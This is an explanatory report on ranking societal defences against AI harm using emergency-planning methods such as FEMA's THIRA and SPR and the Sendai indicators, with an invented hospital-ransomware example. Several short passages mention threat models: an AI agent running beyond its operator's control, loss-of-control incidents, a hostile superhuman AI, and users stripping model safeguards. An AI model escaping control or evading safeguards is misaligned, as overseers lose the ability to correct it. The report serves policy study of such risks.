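# Ranking society's defences against advanced AI with disaster-risk capability assessment

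## What societal defences are and why they need ranking

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including agents that act with little supervision. These systems can help people do harm, and they can also cause harm by malfunctioning. Developers try to limit both kinds of harm by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and deciding who gets access. A societal defence is any measure outside the AI system that makes AI-related harm less likely or less damaging. Examples include a DNA supplier checking its orders for dangerous sequences and a hospital keeping offline copies of its records.

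Possible defences far outnumber those any government has the money or staff for, so somebody has to choose among them. Emergency planners face the same problem with floods, earthquakes and epidemics, and they have methods for working out what a society must be able to do in a disaster, how far short it falls, and which shortfall to close first.

### The planners' vocabulary, using a flood

A hazard is a process, event or activity that could cause harm, such as a river flooding a town. If someone intends the harm, say by sabotaging a dam upstream, planners call the hazard a threat. The town's vulnerability is the set of existing conditions that make harm more likely, such as houses on low ground or a single road out. Its coping capacity is whatever helps it absorb the flood, respond and recover soon afterwards, like boats and shelters. Its adaptive capacity is its ability to change policies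 and systems so that later floods do less damage, for instance through the legal power to stop people building on low ground.

None of that is precise enough to budget from, so planners use the idea of a capability, which is the ability to carry out a defined task at a stated scale within a stated time. "Moving 6,000 residents to shelter within 12 hours of a warning" is a capability, but "evacuating people" isn't, because it states no scale or time. If the town adopts that figure as its capability target and an exercise shows that it can move only 2,500 people in the time, the capability gap is 3,500 people. The town might expect the county to supply the missing buses when the county has no duty to supply them and no money for them. A gap is an unowned gap if no institution has the duty, authority and money to close it.

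(AI researchers also speak of a model's capabilities, meaning what the model can do. A planner's capability belongs to the people and institutions that respond.)

Three kinds of method build on this vocabulary. Scenario-based methods, such as the US process THIRA, start from a description of a disaster and derive the capability targets a response would have to meet. Monitoring indicators, such as those of the UN's Sendai Framework on disaster risk reduction, track the same quantities over time to show whether losses are falling and preparations are improving. Composite indices combine many indicators into one score, using chosen weights, so that analysts can compare whole countries.

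### Where a defence can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a good map of where defences against AI harm can act. It traces harm through five steps, from the development of an AI capability to its final impact. The paper uses the term "capability-modifying" for interventions on development and diffusion, which change the technology or who can get it. It uses "adaptation" for all later interventions, which take the technology and its spread as given and change the society around it. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

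| Step | In the phishing case | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing messages | Training the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals gain access to the model | Offering the model only through a service the company controls |
| Use | A criminal writes to an arms manufacturer's staff | *Avoidance:* making staff names and contact details harder to find |
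| Initial harm | The criminal gets into sensitive files | *Defence:* anti-phishing training; letting very few people open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and builds the weapon | *Remedy:* planting misleading documents among the real ones |

Bernardi and colleagues admit that the boundaries are a little loose. Prosecution, for example, happens after the harm, but they classify it as avoidance because its main use is to deter future attackers.

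The paper argues that making models safe is not enough, partly because they are getting cheaper to train. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Overseeing every developer gets harder as their number grows, and some will release models without safeguards. Users who hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Weights also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate uses, since a model without information on virology is less useful both to a bioterrorist and to a student learning how to fight disease.

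Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build flood defences. Road safety is another precedent. Deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, according to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that accompanies their framework. Seatbelts, airbags, enforced speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped. This is an encouraging sign that societies can adapt, but they may do so slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after the danger was common knowledge.

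To adapt deliberately, a society has to keep repeating a three-step cycle. It identifies and assesses risks, does the same for possible responses, then carries out the suitable ones and measures whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going.

The framework offers little help with ranking, which belongs in its second step. Bernardi and colleagues call for weighing cost-effectiveness and the effect on beneficial uses, but do not do this themselves. Their examples range from public awareness campaigns to backup power for hospitals and, in extreme cases, rerunning an election. They expressly make no claim about the merits of any of these. They offer the framework as an aid to brainstorming, and a ministry that used it well would finish with a long, unranked list.

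### What the evidence covers

There is also no body of results from which to rank the defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reviewed these measures and called current efforts "uneven and largely untested". It uses "resilience" more broadly than Bernardi and colleagues do, for the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Against a biological attack, screening DNA orders helps society resist, early detection networks and contact tracing help it absorb the shock, stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics help it recover, and stronger international biosecurity rules help it adapt.

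The unevenness is partly because some measures are older than others. Organisations have run incident response protocols for cyberattacks for years, whereas software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. For most measures, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context, and the examples in their table come from cases that didn't involve AI. This probably matters more for some measures than others. Restoring a hospital's files from an offline backup should work much the same whether a person or an AI wrote the malware, but a media-literacy course that taught people to spot clumsy forgeries may help very little against good ones. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability and improve recovery, so planners have some evidence to work from, though it is indirect.

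Defences also depend on one another, so scoring them one at a time is risky. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. An assessor who had looked only at the airports would have rated them ready. Some defences can even help attackers. For example, people who want to exploit software flaws can find them with the same tools that others use to find and patch them.

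Resilience is underfunded relative to the task because its benefits spread across everyone, which gives each party an incentive to let others pay. Bengio and colleagues list up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The one very large sum, a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, covers several causes, including resilience.

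With budgets like these, organisations rank whether or not they have a method. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *Navigating the uncharted* that its Societal Resilience team chose where to start by looking for serious harms that current or near-term systems could enable and that the team believes it can feasibly track, monitor and mitigate. This produced four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI systems, fraud and crime, and financial instability. Feasibility is a sensible test for a research team, but it would be a bad rule for a whole society because it would push the hazards that are hardest to measure down the list regardless of their size.

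### How much of the load defences can carry

People who agree that societal defences are useful still disagree sharply about how far to rely on them. The case for relying on them heavily comes mainly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that governments should centre AI policy on resilience and reject nonproliferation, or limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

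Their argument, extended in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), begins with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are common knowledge, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months. Restrictions therefore delay the spread of AI capabilities only briefly, and maintaining them would take ever more intrusive measures, such as licences for each model release. If the restrictions then fail, no other defence is in place. Resilience spreads the defences out, and it works wherever the attack comes from.

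Kapoor and Narayanan also appeal to history. When worms began to spread across the internet, defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools that find vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and they became core defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful. For a while teenagers could bring down major websites, and they expect under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They also think governments neglect resilience because it demands ordinary competence from many agencies at once, while restricting a few companies takes only one decision by the executive. This is a problem for their own argument, since a strategy that depends on good administration will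 do badly where administration is poor.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, however good the safety devices. Jackson, writing for the research organisation RAND, expects such accidents once companies put AI agents into these systems. A country that absorbs frequent incidents with little loss could then be better off than one that reached advanced AI first. However, Jackson mainly has in mind incidents far less severe than the national catastrophes that most worry people who put prevention first.

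In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, fears that AI will enable people who want to make biological weapons to do so, when until now they have seldom had the ability. Once someone releases a pathogen, defenders are at a disadvantage because it spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising huge numbers of people very quickly. Much of the damage comes before the response. Amodei still wants investment in vaccines and early detection, but expects preventive safeguards to remain the main defence in biology until technology improves the defenders' position. He is more hopeful that defence could keep up with cyberattacks.

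The AI Futures Project (2025), a forecasting group replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, worries instead that the adversary might be the AI itself. The group granted that ordinary controls are useful while AI stays near human level, if only to buy time. But spam filters and browser protections work because attackers have limited resources and never fully escape the law. A hostile system far more capable than any human would face neither constraint, so the group would rather make sure that no such system wants to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this danger as speculative and think probability estimates for it have no real foundation. The AI Futures Project replied by pointing to early 2020, when people dismissed a coming pandemic because the evidence for it still rested on assumptions. This part of the dispute depends on a forecast of how capable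 AI will become, so no study of emergency services can settle it.

Societal defences may still be useful against a harm that nobody could reverse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, it recommends investing in resilience immediately, so that the system would have fewer targets to attack.

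On biology, the two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan list better screening of DNA orders among their resilience measures, and Amodei supports mandatory screening as a complement to safeguards on models. Screening is a societal defence that is also preventive. Bernardi and colleagues' term for this is avoidance, because screening acts before anyone has released a pathogen. Amodei's point about the speed of pathogens is therefore an argument against relying on remedies, but not against screening. A defence's rank should depend partly on where it acts in the chain, and earlier defences should get more weight for harms that spread fast.

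Some people think the response need not be slow. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls resilience "the only viable defense" against the misuse of AI models that design proteins. It proposes a national system for rapid drug manufacturing and emergency approvals, with regular tests. A capability target would make it possible to judge whether such a system could outpace an outbreak, because it requires estimating how many doses the system could deliver and in how many days.

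Several recent documents take a position between the camps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which covers AI models whose weights anyone can download, argues that preparedness should reinforce governance at the source, not replace it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes resilience as necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes legal duties for developers alongside public investment in resilience. It warns that disease surveillance, stockpiles, hardened infrastructure and response capacity take years to build and can't be set up in the middle of a crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI gain a few months at most. If both estimates are roughly right, delay alone will not leave enough time to build the slow defences. Governments would have to start those well before they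 are sure they need them, and use any months gained through restrictions for the defences that are quicker to build.

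## Turning hazard scenarios into capability targets and gaps

Every US state that takes federal preparedness grants must estimate each year what it could do in a disaster and how far that falls short of what it would need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the process. The response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 went so badly that Congress passed a law the next year requiring a national preparedness system and annual reports from the states. High-risk urban areas and tribes that take the grants now report too.

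A community first decides what it should be able to do, through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). It then estimates what it can do now and works out the gap, through the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR). Communities repeat the SPR every year but the THIRA only every three years, which is a long time in AI. FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* reduces the THIRA to three questions: what could happen here, what would it do to the community, and what capabilities should the community therefore have? The third edition of FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201* (2018) gives detailed instructions.

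Both halves use a fixed list of 32 "core capabilities", such as Fire Management and Suppression, Housing, and Cybersecurity. The list covers five kinds of work: preventing terrorist attacks, protecting people and assets, reducing the damage from future disasters, responding, and recovering. Three entries (Planning, Public Information and Warning, and Operational Coordination) apply to all five. The term "core capability" is slightly misleading, because an entry such as Housing becomes a capability in the planner's sense only once a community specifies a scale and a deadline.

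### From a scenario to a target

To get onto a community's list, a hazard must be reasonably likely to affect the community and must be the one that most challenges its ability to deliver at least one of the 32 core capabilities.

Cyberattacks easily meet the first criterion. According to FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, they topped the list of threats that communities thought most likely every year from 2019 to 2023. Communities also named them as the threat that would most stress their capabilities from 2020 to 2022, but earthquakes and hurricanes overtook them in 2023.

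The second criterion keeps lists short. If a hurricane would fill more shelters, cut off more power and block more roads than any flood the state can foresee, planners leave the flood off the list, because a state that is ready for the hurricane should be able to handle the flood. This shortcut is sensible when hazards do the same kind of damage in different amounts, but it is riskier for AI-related hazards. If a hurricane would close more hospitals than ransomware, a planner could base the hospital target on the hurricane and buy generators, which don't help when the power is on but patient records are locked. Ransomware would probably still be listed under Cybersecurity, but planners could overlook its effect on hospitals.

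Next, the community writes a context description for each hazard on the list, including where it strikes, when, and how severe it is. These details affect the impact estimates. An earthquake during school hours, for example, requires different rescue work from one at night. The community then estimates the impacts using FEMA's standard wording, which leaves blanks for figures such as the number of people who need shelter or the number of customers without power. Because every community fills in the same blanks, FEMA can compare and combine the results.

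FEMA has also done this for the whole country. *National Preparedness* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the nine catastrophic scenarios in FEMA's 2019 national THIRA. In the pandemic scenario, a new strain of influenza appears in the Washington area in early October. About 30% of the population becomes severely ill, existing vaccines don't work, and a new one could be months from mass production. Hospitals run short of beds and equipment, and staff absences disrupt the utilities and the police. FEMA published its outline of the exercise in July 2019, a few months before Covid-19 appeared. So planners can imagine a disaster fairly accurately and still have very little time to prepare for it.

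In the last step of the THIRA, a community sets its capability target, which combines an impact with a timeframe. It does this by filling in the numbers in a standard sentence from FEMA. In an illustrative example from GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025), a state aims to start cleaning up 1,000 releases of hazardous material within a week of an incident. It has the capacity to start on 600 in that time, so it has reached 60% of its target.

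Of the two numbers in a target, the impact comes from the scenario, so better modelling can improve it. The time is mostly a judgement about how long people can go without something, and it can't be settled by modelling alone. A planner can therefore shrink the gap by choosing a later deadline.

### A worked example: forty hospitals

Suppose a state wants to prepare for ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. This example and its numbers are invented.

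The context description is set on a weekday in January, when the wards are full of flu patients. A criminal group uses AI agents to break into a maintenance program that many hospitals share. By evening, 40 hospitals have lost their patient records, laboratory systems and scheduling, and are turning ambulances away. The main impact is 40 healthcare facilities out of action, and the state sets a target of restoring all 40 within 72 hours.

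This kind of target fits the existing system quite well. Restoring healthcare facilities falls under the core capability Health and Social Services, and GAO lists how quickly they recover among the 22 targets in the national THIRA. The state still has to define "restored", since a hospital could reopen its emergency department weeks before it repairs every system. Here, "restored" means that a hospital can admit patients and read their records.

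In the SPR, the state then accounts for its capability much as a business accounts for its stock:

| Quantity | Calculation | Hospitals the state can restore in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at the start of the year | Last year's closing figure | 16 |
| Capability lost | Estimate | 4 |
| Capability sustained | 16 − 4 | 12 |
| Capability built | Estimate | 2 |
| Current capability | 12 + 2 | 14 |
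| Capability gap | 40 − 14 | 26 |

The gap is 26 out of 40 hospitals, or 65%. Perhaps the state lost capability for four hospitals because a contract with a computer-security firm lapsed, and gained it for two that started keeping offline backups. The backups were probably worth the money, but the state still ended the year with capability for two fewer hospitals. Someone who saw only the current figure of 14 would miss this, and might fund more backups when renewing the contract would do twice as much good.

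The state also has to explain the gap under five headings: planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. For the hospitals, the planning problem might be that nobody has agreed which ones to restore first. The organisational problem might be too few specialists, and the equipment problem a lack of clean servers. Nurses may have no training in running a ward on paper, and most hospitals may never have held an exercise in restoring their systems from a backup. Some of these problems cost far more to fix than others. Agreeing on an order of restoration takes a few meetings, whereas hiring specialists means competing with banks for them. This breakdown is arguably more useful than the 65% for deciding what to fix first.

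Finally, the state rates its confidence in its estimate. The rating should be low if the figure of 14 came from a questionnaire to hospital managers, but could be much higher if it came from timed exercises in which hospitals restored their systems.

Even honest answers can understate the gap when organisations depend on the same supplier. Suppose eight of the 14 hospitals rely on the same security firm, which can handle only three at a time. Each of the eight can truthfully report that it would be running again within 72 hours, because each assumes that it alone is attacked. If all of them go down together, the state can restore only nine hospitals (the six that don't use the firm, plus three), and the true gap is 31 hospitals, or about 78%. The same kind of dependence delayed New York's flights after Hurricane Sandy. If AI makes it easier to attack many organisations at once, adding up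 separate estimates will become more misleading.

The gap also depends on the deadline. If the state could restore 30 hospitals within a week, switching to a one-week target would cut the gap from 65% to 25% without any change in the hospitals. Assessors should therefore always report a gap alongside the target used to calculate it.

### Which AI harms fit the list

FEMA built the list of core capabilities around terrorism, accidents and natural disasters. Some AI-related harms still fit the list well, but others don't match any capability on it. The matches below follow from the official definitions, though some are debatable.

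| AI-related harm | Closest core capabilities | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware disables hospitals | Cybersecurity; Health and Social Services; Public Health, Healthcare, and Emergency Medical Services | Little |
| Attackers use AI to shut down power or water | Cybersecurity; Infrastructure Systems | Little |
| Someone uses AI to help make and release a pathogen | Screening, Search, and Detection; Public Health, Healthcare, and Emergency Medical Services; Fatality Management Services | No entry specifically for checking DNA orders or for making new vaccines quickly |
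| A fake video of an official tells residents to evacuate | Public Information and Warning | Helping residents tell which message is genuine |
| An AI agent keeps running outside its operator's control | Cybersecurity; Interdiction and Disruption | Finding and shutting down every copy |
| AI-generated propaganda wears away trust in news or elections | None | Nearly everything |
| People come to depend on AI for decisions or companionship | None | Everything |

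Disaster-risk capability assessment fits well when AI causes or worsens a familiar kind of emergency. For an emergency manager restoring the water supply, it makes little difference whether a person or an AI agent broke into the pumping station.

The harms that fit this process poorly mostly have no clear beginning. FEMA's standard targets measure time from the start of an incident. That makes sense for an earthquake, but it is hard to date when people began to trust the news less or rely too heavily on a chatbot. Overreliance on AI and emotional dependence on it are priorities for the UK AI Security Institute, but neither could be included in a THIRA as the process stands. A government could measure time from detection instead, or drop deadlines for these harms and track them with indicators.

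GAO shows that the standard targets for public warnings count the people whom a state can reach with information, including people with disabilities and people with limited English. A state could score 100% even if half of the people it reached believed an earlier forged message. To cover this, planners would need a target for the number of people who receive a correction and can verify it.

FEMA recognized part of the problem in its 2024 report, warning that AI lets determined adversaries "strike harder and with less warning". It expected larger cyberattacks and more believable foreign influence campaigns, and it thought AI could make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also described the loss of trust in digital content as distinct from traditional cybersecurity threats and in need of more research, which comes close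 to admitting that the Cybersecurity heading doesn't cover it. However, the two recommendations in the report's summary, which concern support for high-risk communities and more inclusive planning, don't mention AI.

The same report leaves out the preparedness of the companies that own and operate critical infrastructure, which FEMA considered beyond its scope. This omission is moderate for a flood, since public agencies do much of the rescuing and sheltering, but very large for ransomware, since the company that runs a computer network and the contractors it hires have much of the ability to restore it. A state that surveys only its own agencies will miss that ability.

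### How Europe and the United Nations differ

The European Commission took another approach in its 2015 *Risk Management Capability Assessment Guidelines*. The guidelines define capability as the ability of a country or region to reduce, adapt to or mitigate its risks to a level it finds acceptable. Assessors check whether the authorities have the administrative, technical and financial capacity to assess risks, plan for them, and carry out prevention and preparedness measures. They typically ask whether responsibilities are clear, staff have the right expertise, and money is available.

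For the hospital attack, a European assessor would ask which authority is in charge, whether it has a plan, and whether it has a budget for it. An American assessor would ask how many hospitals could reopen within 72 hours. A country could do well on the European questions and badly on the American one, because an authority with a clear mandate and a good plan may still have only three specialists. Conversely, a state might be able to restore many hospitals because of one energetic official and an informal arrangement with a local firm, but lose most of that ability when the official retires.

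The two approaches therefore complement each other. The European questions are better for finding work that nobody has a duty to do, and they suit slow harms because they don't measure time from an incident. But they give no quantity to compare with a target, so they can't show whether a gap is closing. For AI-related hazards, it would make sense to ask the European questions first, at least where no institution has taken on the task, because a capability target for shutting down a runaway AI agent would mean little if no agency had agreed to meet it.

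In 2021 the United Nations' disaster risk reduction office and the International Science Council published a shared vocabulary of 302 hazards, each profiled with a definition and notes on how to measure it. That edition has no profile for AI itself. It lists malware, data breaches and outages as cyber hazards, a group within the technological category, and infectious diseases as biological hazards, whatever their origin.

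This classification by type of damage has the same strengths and weaknesses as FEMA's list. It works for response, since doctors treat a disease in much the same way whether or not AI helped someone create it. It is less useful for estimating how often attacks will happen or how many places they will hit at once, because AI is most likely to change these. A planner could keep the UN's categories and add a note to each scenario on how AI would affect its likelihood, speed and scale. That seems better than creating a single "AI hazard", which would lump together a pathogen, a forged video and a hospital locked out of its computers, and would have no sensible capability target.

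### What happened when auditors looked

Finding a gap helps only if someone then closes it. The American record of closing gaps is discouraging, and it is especially relevant to AI defences because cybersecurity was one of the weak areas.

From 2012 to 2017 the states and territories rated themselves from 1 to 5 on each core capability, separately for planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. The 56 states and territories (counting the District of Columbia) produced about 280 ratings per capability each year. GAO found that 54% of the cybersecurity ratings were in the lowest category, a 1 or a 2, in 2013, and 46% in 2017. For disaster housing, the share fell from 56% to 51%. The process had been identifying gaps since 2012, so the slow progress can't be explained by a lack of awareness of them.

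Between 2013 and 2018, states and other recipients directed about 87% of $8.3 billion in preparedness grants to areas where they already rated themselves highest. Recovery got about 1%, or $78 million, and only $2.4 million of that went to disaster housing. FEMA encouraged recipients to spend more on their weakest capabilities but didn't require it.

The officials GAO interviewed had reasons for this. Existing capabilities decay unless somebody pays to maintain them, as the "lost" line in the hospital example suggests. One county official said the county would have no functioning emergency management department without a grant to cover his salary. Officials in New York and Texas said jurisdictions often couldn't afford to hire and keep people with the skills to deal with cyberattacks. Some states also regarded housing as the federal government's job. If they had all followed a ranking by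 size of gap, they would have moved money to their weakest capability, and some would have lost the staff who run everything else.

GAO also examined whether FEMA was learning from real disasters. FEMA's policy was to carry out an after-action review, a study of what went well and badly, after every presidentially declared major disaster. By January 2020, it had completed 29% of the reviews for disasters since January 2017. Another 43% were pending or under way, and FEMA had deferred 27% or didn't know their status. This was partly due to staff shortages, since the people who write the reviews are also needed for the next disaster.

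GAO now lists all four of its recommendations to FEMA as implemented. In January 2022 FEMA issued guidance on which reviews to do first, how long they should take, and how to share them. Five months later it launched a system to track the problems the reviews uncover. It also produced the first national SPR, a federal self-assessment, in 2022, and then a strategy estimating the resources needed to close six of 24 national capability gaps. The White House budget office approved the strategy in May 2024, with strategies for the other gaps due in 2025 and 2026. These are real procedural improvements, but the approved estimate came 12 years after the first reported gaps and covers only a quarter of the national ones.

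### Can a state grade itself?

The other complaint about the early ratings was that their meaning was unclear. Two states with the same capability might rate it 3 and 4, and no exercise could prove either wrong. GAO had asked for measurable objectives in 2011, and in 2018 FEMA replaced the ratings with the quantities the SPR uses now, such as the number of people a community can shelter within 48 hours.

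This was a big improvement, since an exercise can test a number like that. But the change meant the 2018 figures weren't comparable with earlier years, so GAO left them out of its comparison, and we can't tell from the two sets of results whether cybersecurity improved across the change.

States still report the new figures themselves and set their own targets. GAO's 2025 report examined 33 disaster-response targets in the 2024 self-assessments of ten states that had recently suffered hurricanes, wildfires or floods. One state said it could fully meet 90% of its targets, and another said 12%. Five of the ten were below 20%, and three were above 75%.

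The differences were just as large within single tasks:

| Task | Lowest state | Median | Highest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating across jurisdictions | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Updating emergency plans across jurisdictions | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Triage and medical treatment | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Restoring power | 20% | 88% | 100% |
| Providing emergency shelter | 0% | 61% | 100% |
| Search and rescue | 10% | 45% | 100% |
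| Moving people to temporary housing | 10% | 40% | 100% |

*Share of its own target that each state said it could meet, from GAO's review of ten states.*

Some states are probably several times better prepared than others, since FEMA officials told GAO that money, staff and experience vary a great deal. But the percentages don't measure that difference because, as GAO warns, the states assess themselves against targets they chose. Suppose two states can each rescue 500 people in three days. If one sets a target of 500 and the other a target of 5,000, they will report 100% and 10% despite having the same capacity. The state with the lower score may have taken the hazard more seriously. GAO also warns that the ten states don't represent the country.

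Comparing tasks is a little safer than comparing states, because each state's habits affect all its answers. Scores are highest for planning and coordination and lowest for work that involves moving or housing large numbers of people. States may really be better at planning, but it is also easier to declare a plan up to date than to claim beds for 20,000 people when you don't have them. I expect the same pattern in assessments of AI-related hazards, because a ministry can write an incident plan in a month but needs years to train the people who would carry it out.

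Real disasters provide some check on the figures. Officials told GAO that disasters sometimes showed they were less prepared than they had reported, and some states lowered their housing ratings after the hurricanes of 2017 and 2018. North Carolina did so after Hurricane Florence, when it couldn't house everyone who needed help immediately. In Craven County, hundreds of people stayed in emergency shelters while travel trailers that an inventory would have counted as housing stood empty, because of coordination problems with the contractors who had to deliver and prepare them.

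This is good evidence that self-assessments can be too optimistic, but it does little to show how large the error usually is. GAO interviewed officials in only five states and cautions against generalising from them. A better test would compare what each state claimed it could do before a disaster with what it managed during one, across many disasters. After-action reviews are an obvious source for that comparison, so the 29% completion rate also makes self-assessments harder to check. Outside researchers have the further problem that FEMA restricts the communities' data to official use, although each community may publish its own.

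Incentives could push the figures in either direction. A large gap may help a state argue for more money, while a shrinking gap suggests that it spent the last grant well. The second incentive is built into the *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), from FEMA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS measures the programme's performance partly by how many gaps recipients reduce in high-priority capabilities and by the yearly change in capability levels. FEMA calculates these measures from the recipients' own SPR submissions and other reports.

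Self-assessment is still useful. The people who run a hospital know things about it that no visiting inspector would discover, and their explanations of why a gap exists are probably more reliable than their estimates of its size. It would be sensible to check those estimates by testing a sample. In the invented example, the state could pick five of its 14 reportedly ready hospitals at random and have each try to restore a copy of its systems from backup within 72 hours. If only three succeeded, the best guess for the number of ready hospitals would fall from 14 to about eight. The true number could be quite different because the sample is small, but the test would still be better evidence than another questionnaire.

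### Is the process still required?

The process was still in use in 2026, despite doubts about FEMA's future. In 2025 the US President set up a council to recommend changes to the agency and signalled support for giving states more responsibility for disaster response. This shift would make accurate state assessments more important. It could also reduce the capability they measure, because some states rely heavily on federal money: six told GAO that FEMA grants paid for between 42% and 74% of their emergency management staff.

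In February 2026, FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) proposed to extend the yearly reporting without change. The legal duty to report still comes from the law Congress passed after Katrina. FEMA expects 256 states, territories, urban areas and tribes to spend about 350 hours each per year on their responses, or 88,779 hours in total. It estimates that this will cost them roughly $24 million a year combined. The guide hasn't changed either, as New Mexico's emergency management department still refers grant applicants to the third edition (New Mexico DHSEM, 2026).

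On paper, the 2026 grants also remain tied to the results, because DHS tells states and urban areas to spend the money on gaps they identified through the THIRA and SPR. But it reserves much of the money in advance. Recipients must put at least 35% into law enforcement work against terrorism and at least 30% into five national priorities, and a project can count towards both. Cybersecurity is one of the five but has no minimum share, whereas border and immigration enforcement must get at least 10% and election security at least 3%. Every project must also have a clear connection to terrorism. A state with a 65% gap in restoring its hospitals could apply for money to close it, but it would have to show how the work would help against terrorists as well as ordinary criminals.

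## Tracking defences with Sendai-style indicators

A capability gap describes a single moment, but governments also want to know whether they are getting safer from year to year. For disasters, the main shared system for tracking this is the Sendai Framework. UN member states adopted it in Sendai, Japan, in 2015, and it runs until 2030. Governments report their progress on its seven global targets to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR).

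Targets A to D measure losses: deaths (A), people affected (B), direct economic loss relative to GDP (C), and damage to critical infrastructure and basic services (D). Targets E to G measure preparation: national and local strategies (E), international support for developing countries (F), and early warning systems and risk information (G). PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Indicators* lists the 38 indicators governments use to track these targets.

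Countries need to track both losses and preparation, because losses are low in a year without an earthquake even if nobody prepared, and a country can adopt a strategy that nobody follows.

None of the Sendai Framework's seven targets specifies an amount. Under target A, for example, governments aim to "substantially reduce" disaster mortality in 2020–2030 compared with 2005–2015. Without a specified amount, they can use the framework to track whether things are improving, but not to measure a capability gap.

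### How the calculations work

The main indicator for deaths, A-1, is the number of dead and missing people per 100,000 population. A country of 8 million people with 50 dead and 10 missing would have a rate of 60 ÷ 8,000,000 × 100,000 = 0.75. Counting the missing stops a country from lowering its rate by failing to find bodies. It can be hard to decide which deaths to attribute to a disaster. A drowning in a flood clearly counts, but a death three weeks later because the local clinic was still closed is harder to classify.

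Among the early-warning indicators, G-3 is the number of people per 100,000 whom warnings can reach, and G-4 is the percentage of local governments with a plan to act on them. G-2 covers monitoring and forecasting, and G-5 covers whether people can find and use information about their risks. The official wording of G-2 and G-5 is "number of countries that have" these things, but countries can get partial credit. They grade themselves 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, for absent, limited, moderate, substantial or comprehensive achievement.

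The compound indicator, G-1, is the average of G-2 to G-5, with G-3 and G-4 converted to fractions. The *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* (2022) classed countries scoring above 0 and up to 0.5 as having "limited to moderate coverage". G-6, which isn't part of the compound, is the share of people at risk who were protected by evacuation after a warning. It is the only one of the six indicators that measures what people did after they were warned.

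### What the monitoring has found

Governments began reporting through UNDRR's online system in January 2018, and the first cycle reached back to 2015, according to UNDRR's *Technical guidance for monitoring and reporting on progress*. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 41,023 disaster deaths a year for 2015–2024, down from 88,185 for 2005–2014. The death rate fell from 2.11 to 0.75 per 100,000 people. But the rate of people affected more than doubled, from 1,199 to 2,445 per 100,000, or about 123 million people a year.

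The UN's explanation is that countries have become better at saving lives while more people are exposed to disasters. This is plausible, but better counting could explain some of the rise in people affected. Dividing the deaths by the death rates suggests that the figures cover about 4.2 billion people in the first decade and 5.5 billion in the second. World population grew much more slowly, so the figures for the two decades probably don't cover the same countries.

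The death figures also exclude Covid-19, although the framework covers biological hazards. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for UNDRR, puts the pandemic's toll at 6 to 20 million. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 15 to 49 times the yearly average for all the disasters in the official figure. Reporting Covid-19 separately makes practical sense, because including it would hide every change in deaths from floods and earthquakes. But the exclusion means that the falling death rate offers almost no reassurance about an AI-assisted pandemic.

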